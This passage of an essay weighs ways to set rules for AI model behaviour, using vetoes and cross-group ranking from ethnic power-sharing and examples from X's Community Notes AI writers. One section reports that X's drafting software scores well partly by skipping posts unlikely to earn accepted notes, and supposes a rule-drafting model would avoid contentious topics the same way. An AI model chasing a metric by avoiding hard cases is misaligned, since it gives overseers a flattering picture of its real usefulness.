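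The Swiss canton of Bern has a better rule for the government seat it reserves for its French-speaking Jura region. Since 1994, it has multiplied each candidate's vote share in the region by her share in the whole canton and taken the square root. A candidate with 60% in the canton but 10% in the region scores 24%, and loses to one with 35% in the canton and 50% in the region, who scores 42%. This score is the geometric mean, which also gives the order of statements in Polis. The rule stops the majority from choosing the minority's representative on its own, and also requires her to have some support from the majority.

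Drafting software is the most developed possibility. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how X limits how many notes AI systems may propose. Each system has a hit rate, which is its accepted notes minus its rejected ones, divided by all its notes that count. A system with a hit rate of 10% may propose 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% may propose 500. A system can therefore publish many notes only if raters who usually disagree accept its work.

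X's own AI writer, the largest, drafts several versions of a note and uses models trained on past ratings to pick the most promising. It deletes a note if its early ratings are bad, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, also report that the daily number of displayed notes has risen by 86% since AI writers joined. This is good evidence that rewards for cross-group support can shape what software writes.

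But the software succeeds partly by avoiding difficult cases. Before drafting notes, it predicts which posts are likely to get an accepted one, and in the largest feed it keeps only 17.1% of the posts. That feed included 73.4% of the posts on which people had written successful notes, but only 55.8% remained after the filter. A drafter of behaviour rules with the same reward might write about politeness and avoid religion, so the developer would have to assign the topics.

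There may also be little competition among drafters. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Horowitz's argument depends on a rival who can offer C something better, which isn't the case when a single drafter dominates.

Software can also revise a draft in response to objections, which could help C more than competition would. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature X introduced in February, in which its Grok model drafts a note and then rewrites it using volunteers' ratings and suggestions. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) suggests training such models to predict how different types of users would rate a note, instead of one overall score. A developer could then see C's likely reaction separately from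 everyone else's.

The result still depends on which score the software maximizes. In the experiment in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), an AI mediator writes four compromise statements, 13 simulated lawmakers rate them, and the system adopts the one with the highest average rating. The lawmakers' comments on what is missing or distorted guide the next revision. The statement with the highest average can still leave one lawmaker as unhappy as C is with Rule 1.

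### When no rule passes

Even a method that protects C from Rule 1 may leave open what the model should do when a user asks for a joke, since Rule 2, on neutral description, doesn't settle it. The model or its developer may then decide. OpenAI expects its models to fill in some details themselves when instructions are incomplete, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says the company may give Claude extra guidelines on specific issues.

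This fallback, the developer's default, can give A or C the stronger position in a negotiation even if their vetoes are identical. Suppose a proposed compromise would allow jokes about religion but not about sacred figures. If the model already jokes about everything, A can block the compromise and keep what it has. If the model already declines all religious jokes, C can do the same.

A developer could at least publish what its model currently does on each topic before the vote. That would not make the default fair, but people would know what they would get by blocking a rule. Anthropic already promises to be open about how Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended.

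Somebody has to decide what counts as neutral, so a neutral default may be less fair than it sounds. Even refusing to discuss a topic "is itself a form of agenda", according to the February 2025 Model Spec, as quoted in Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. It might be better to use the proposal with the highest cross-group score on each topic as a temporary default, even if it falls below the cut-off. The model would then always have a rule that people had voted on, though perhaps few of them liked it.

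User choice can also reduce disputes. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to customisable models within safety limits. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that businesses building on these models can override the defaults for objectivity and neutrality. But choice does not help a believer who objects to what the model tells other people, and anyone who never changes a setting still gets the default.

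A time limit on vetoes would prevent permanent deadlock, but A could wait for C's veto to run out. Horowitz notes that minorities strong enough to win guarantees normally refuse to let them expire. South Africa's 1994 interim constitution was an exception, under unusual conditions. It would be fairer to C to put the time limit on the developer's default instead. If the default expired with the next model and the highest-scoring unblocked proposal replaced it, the group that liked the default could not hold out forever.

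### Whether vetoes and rewards are compatible

Combining the two approaches would make sense if neither undermined the other. Bogaards examined six places that combine power-sharing with incentives for cross-group support and found that the combination sometimes helps and sometimes hurts.

In Burundi, guaranteed representation helps make parties multi-ethnic. The constitution requires the National Assembly to be 60% Hutu and 40% Tutsi, and party lists must be multi-ethnic. As a result, a third of the ruling party's members in the Assembly are Tutsi, even though the party began as a Hutu rebel group. In Fiji, guaranteed representation seems to have clashed with vote pooling. The 1997 constitution entitled any party with at least 10% of the seats to a place in the cabinet. Horowitz argued that this weakened vote pooling, because a small party could campaign for its own group alone and still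 join the government.

Bogaards also says that nobody has properly tested the claim that Northern Ireland's vetoes strengthen parties that represent only one community. One study he cites found that the veto had hampered cross-community parties, but that informal structures were more to blame. Another found no basis for the Alliance Party's complaint that the veto had lost it votes.

Whether a group's veto over AI rules encourages compromise probably depends largely on when the group uses it. Bogaards points out that a mutual veto encourages vote pooling if it applies to an election, because the winner then needs support from every group with a veto. Similarly, if C's members vote directly on a rule that needs their consent, the rule's sponsors have a reason to write something C can accept. But if C's representatives decide afterwards, they may win more praise from C by holding out.

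Requiring consent during the vote can mean that nothing passes. Until 2007, Northern Ireland's Assembly needed majorities on both sides to elect its First Minister and deputy First Minister. The parties had so much trouble filling the posts that they agreed to replace the rule.

### Which designs get adopted

In his later work, Horowitz argues that majorities want majority rule and minorities want guarantees against it. A majority therefore accepts vetoes only when it is temporarily weak, often after a long period of violence. It is more likely to accept vote pooling when it is divided and one of its parties needs minority votes, as happened in Malaysia. Occasionally nobody can tell who will need protection next, as was the case when Nigeria adopted its distribution requirement.

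These conditions are rare. Horowitz counted 78 countries with serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010. Only about 20 adopted any kind of power-sharing in central government, and between four and six sustained it reasonably well. Majorities tend to weaken vote pooling over time, for instance by redrawing electoral districts, while vetoes tend to be hard to remove even when they cause deadlock, because minorities fear the alternatives more than deadlock.

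Horowitz (2008) argues in *Conciliatory Institutions and Constitutional Processes in Post-Conflict States* that countries fail to adopt a coherent set of institutions mainly because of how they write their constitutions. But institutions can be useful without being perfectly coherent. In Indonesia, for example, a haphazard process lasting several years may have produced a durable democracy, according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Constitutional Design*.

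An AI company chooses the method even though it is neither the majority nor the minority. It has good reasons to prefer bridging, which tends to produce inoffensive rules and gives outsiders no rights against the company. A veto would restrict the company as well as the majority. Bridging is therefore easier to adopt than a veto, but also easier to weaken. A company that disliked the results could change the cut-off or the number of groups, much as Malaysian politicians changed the districts, and few participants would notice.

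Nigeria's experience suggests fixing these settings before anyone sees the proposals. This would reduce the temptation to adjust them for a particular result, but group A would still know it was the largest.

### One possible combination

A developer could use cross-group ranking for most rules and keep a veto for a short list of interests. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project that tried cross-group ranking with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. One ranking method scored each statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group, and the other worked like the Community Notes algorithm. The participants were already working for peace, so they probably agreed more easily than the general public would.

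For AI rules, the developer would first publish the topics, the cut-off and the model's current behaviour. Sponsors and drafting software would submit several proposals on each topic, then revise them after a trial round showed how each group voted. The proposal with the highest geometric mean of the groups' approval rates would win if it met the cut-off and had an overall majority. Unlike the usual Polis score, the geometric mean doesn't make a fixed cut-off stricter when there are more groups.

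The veto would cover interests the developer had listed in advance, such as access for disabled people or freedom from mockery of what a religion holds sacred. Because the list would name interests instead of groups, any 50 participants, including members of a cross-cutting minority, could challenge a winning proposal. An independent panel would decide whether the proposal seriously harmed a listed interest. If so, the next-highest proposal that met the same conditions would replace it.

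In the invented consultation, this would protect C from a clustering mistake. Suppose the four rules compete on one topic and the software merges B and C. Rule 1 would then win with a geometric mean of 67%, just ahead of Rule 2's 65%. C could challenge Rule 1 as mockery, and if the panel agreed, the developer would adopt Rule 2. C still wouldn't get Rule 3 unless someone redrafted it to win a majority.

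A simpler option is to combine the protections in one formula, as Dong and colleagues do with their approval-weighted core. In the median CoVal case, the least popular response it permitted had 80% approval. Adding a step that compares the permitted responses in pairs raised this to 100%. The formula needs no panel, but it also couldn't help C against Rule 1.

The panel is the weakest part of the combined design. Challenges would be easy to bring, so the panel might have to temporarily bar people who lose one from bringing another on the same topic. More importantly, if the developer wrote the list and appointed the panel, C would again depend on the developer's goodwill. Participants could instead use veto by consumption to choose each panel member. With ten candidates for a place, even a group as small as C could block the one it trusted least.
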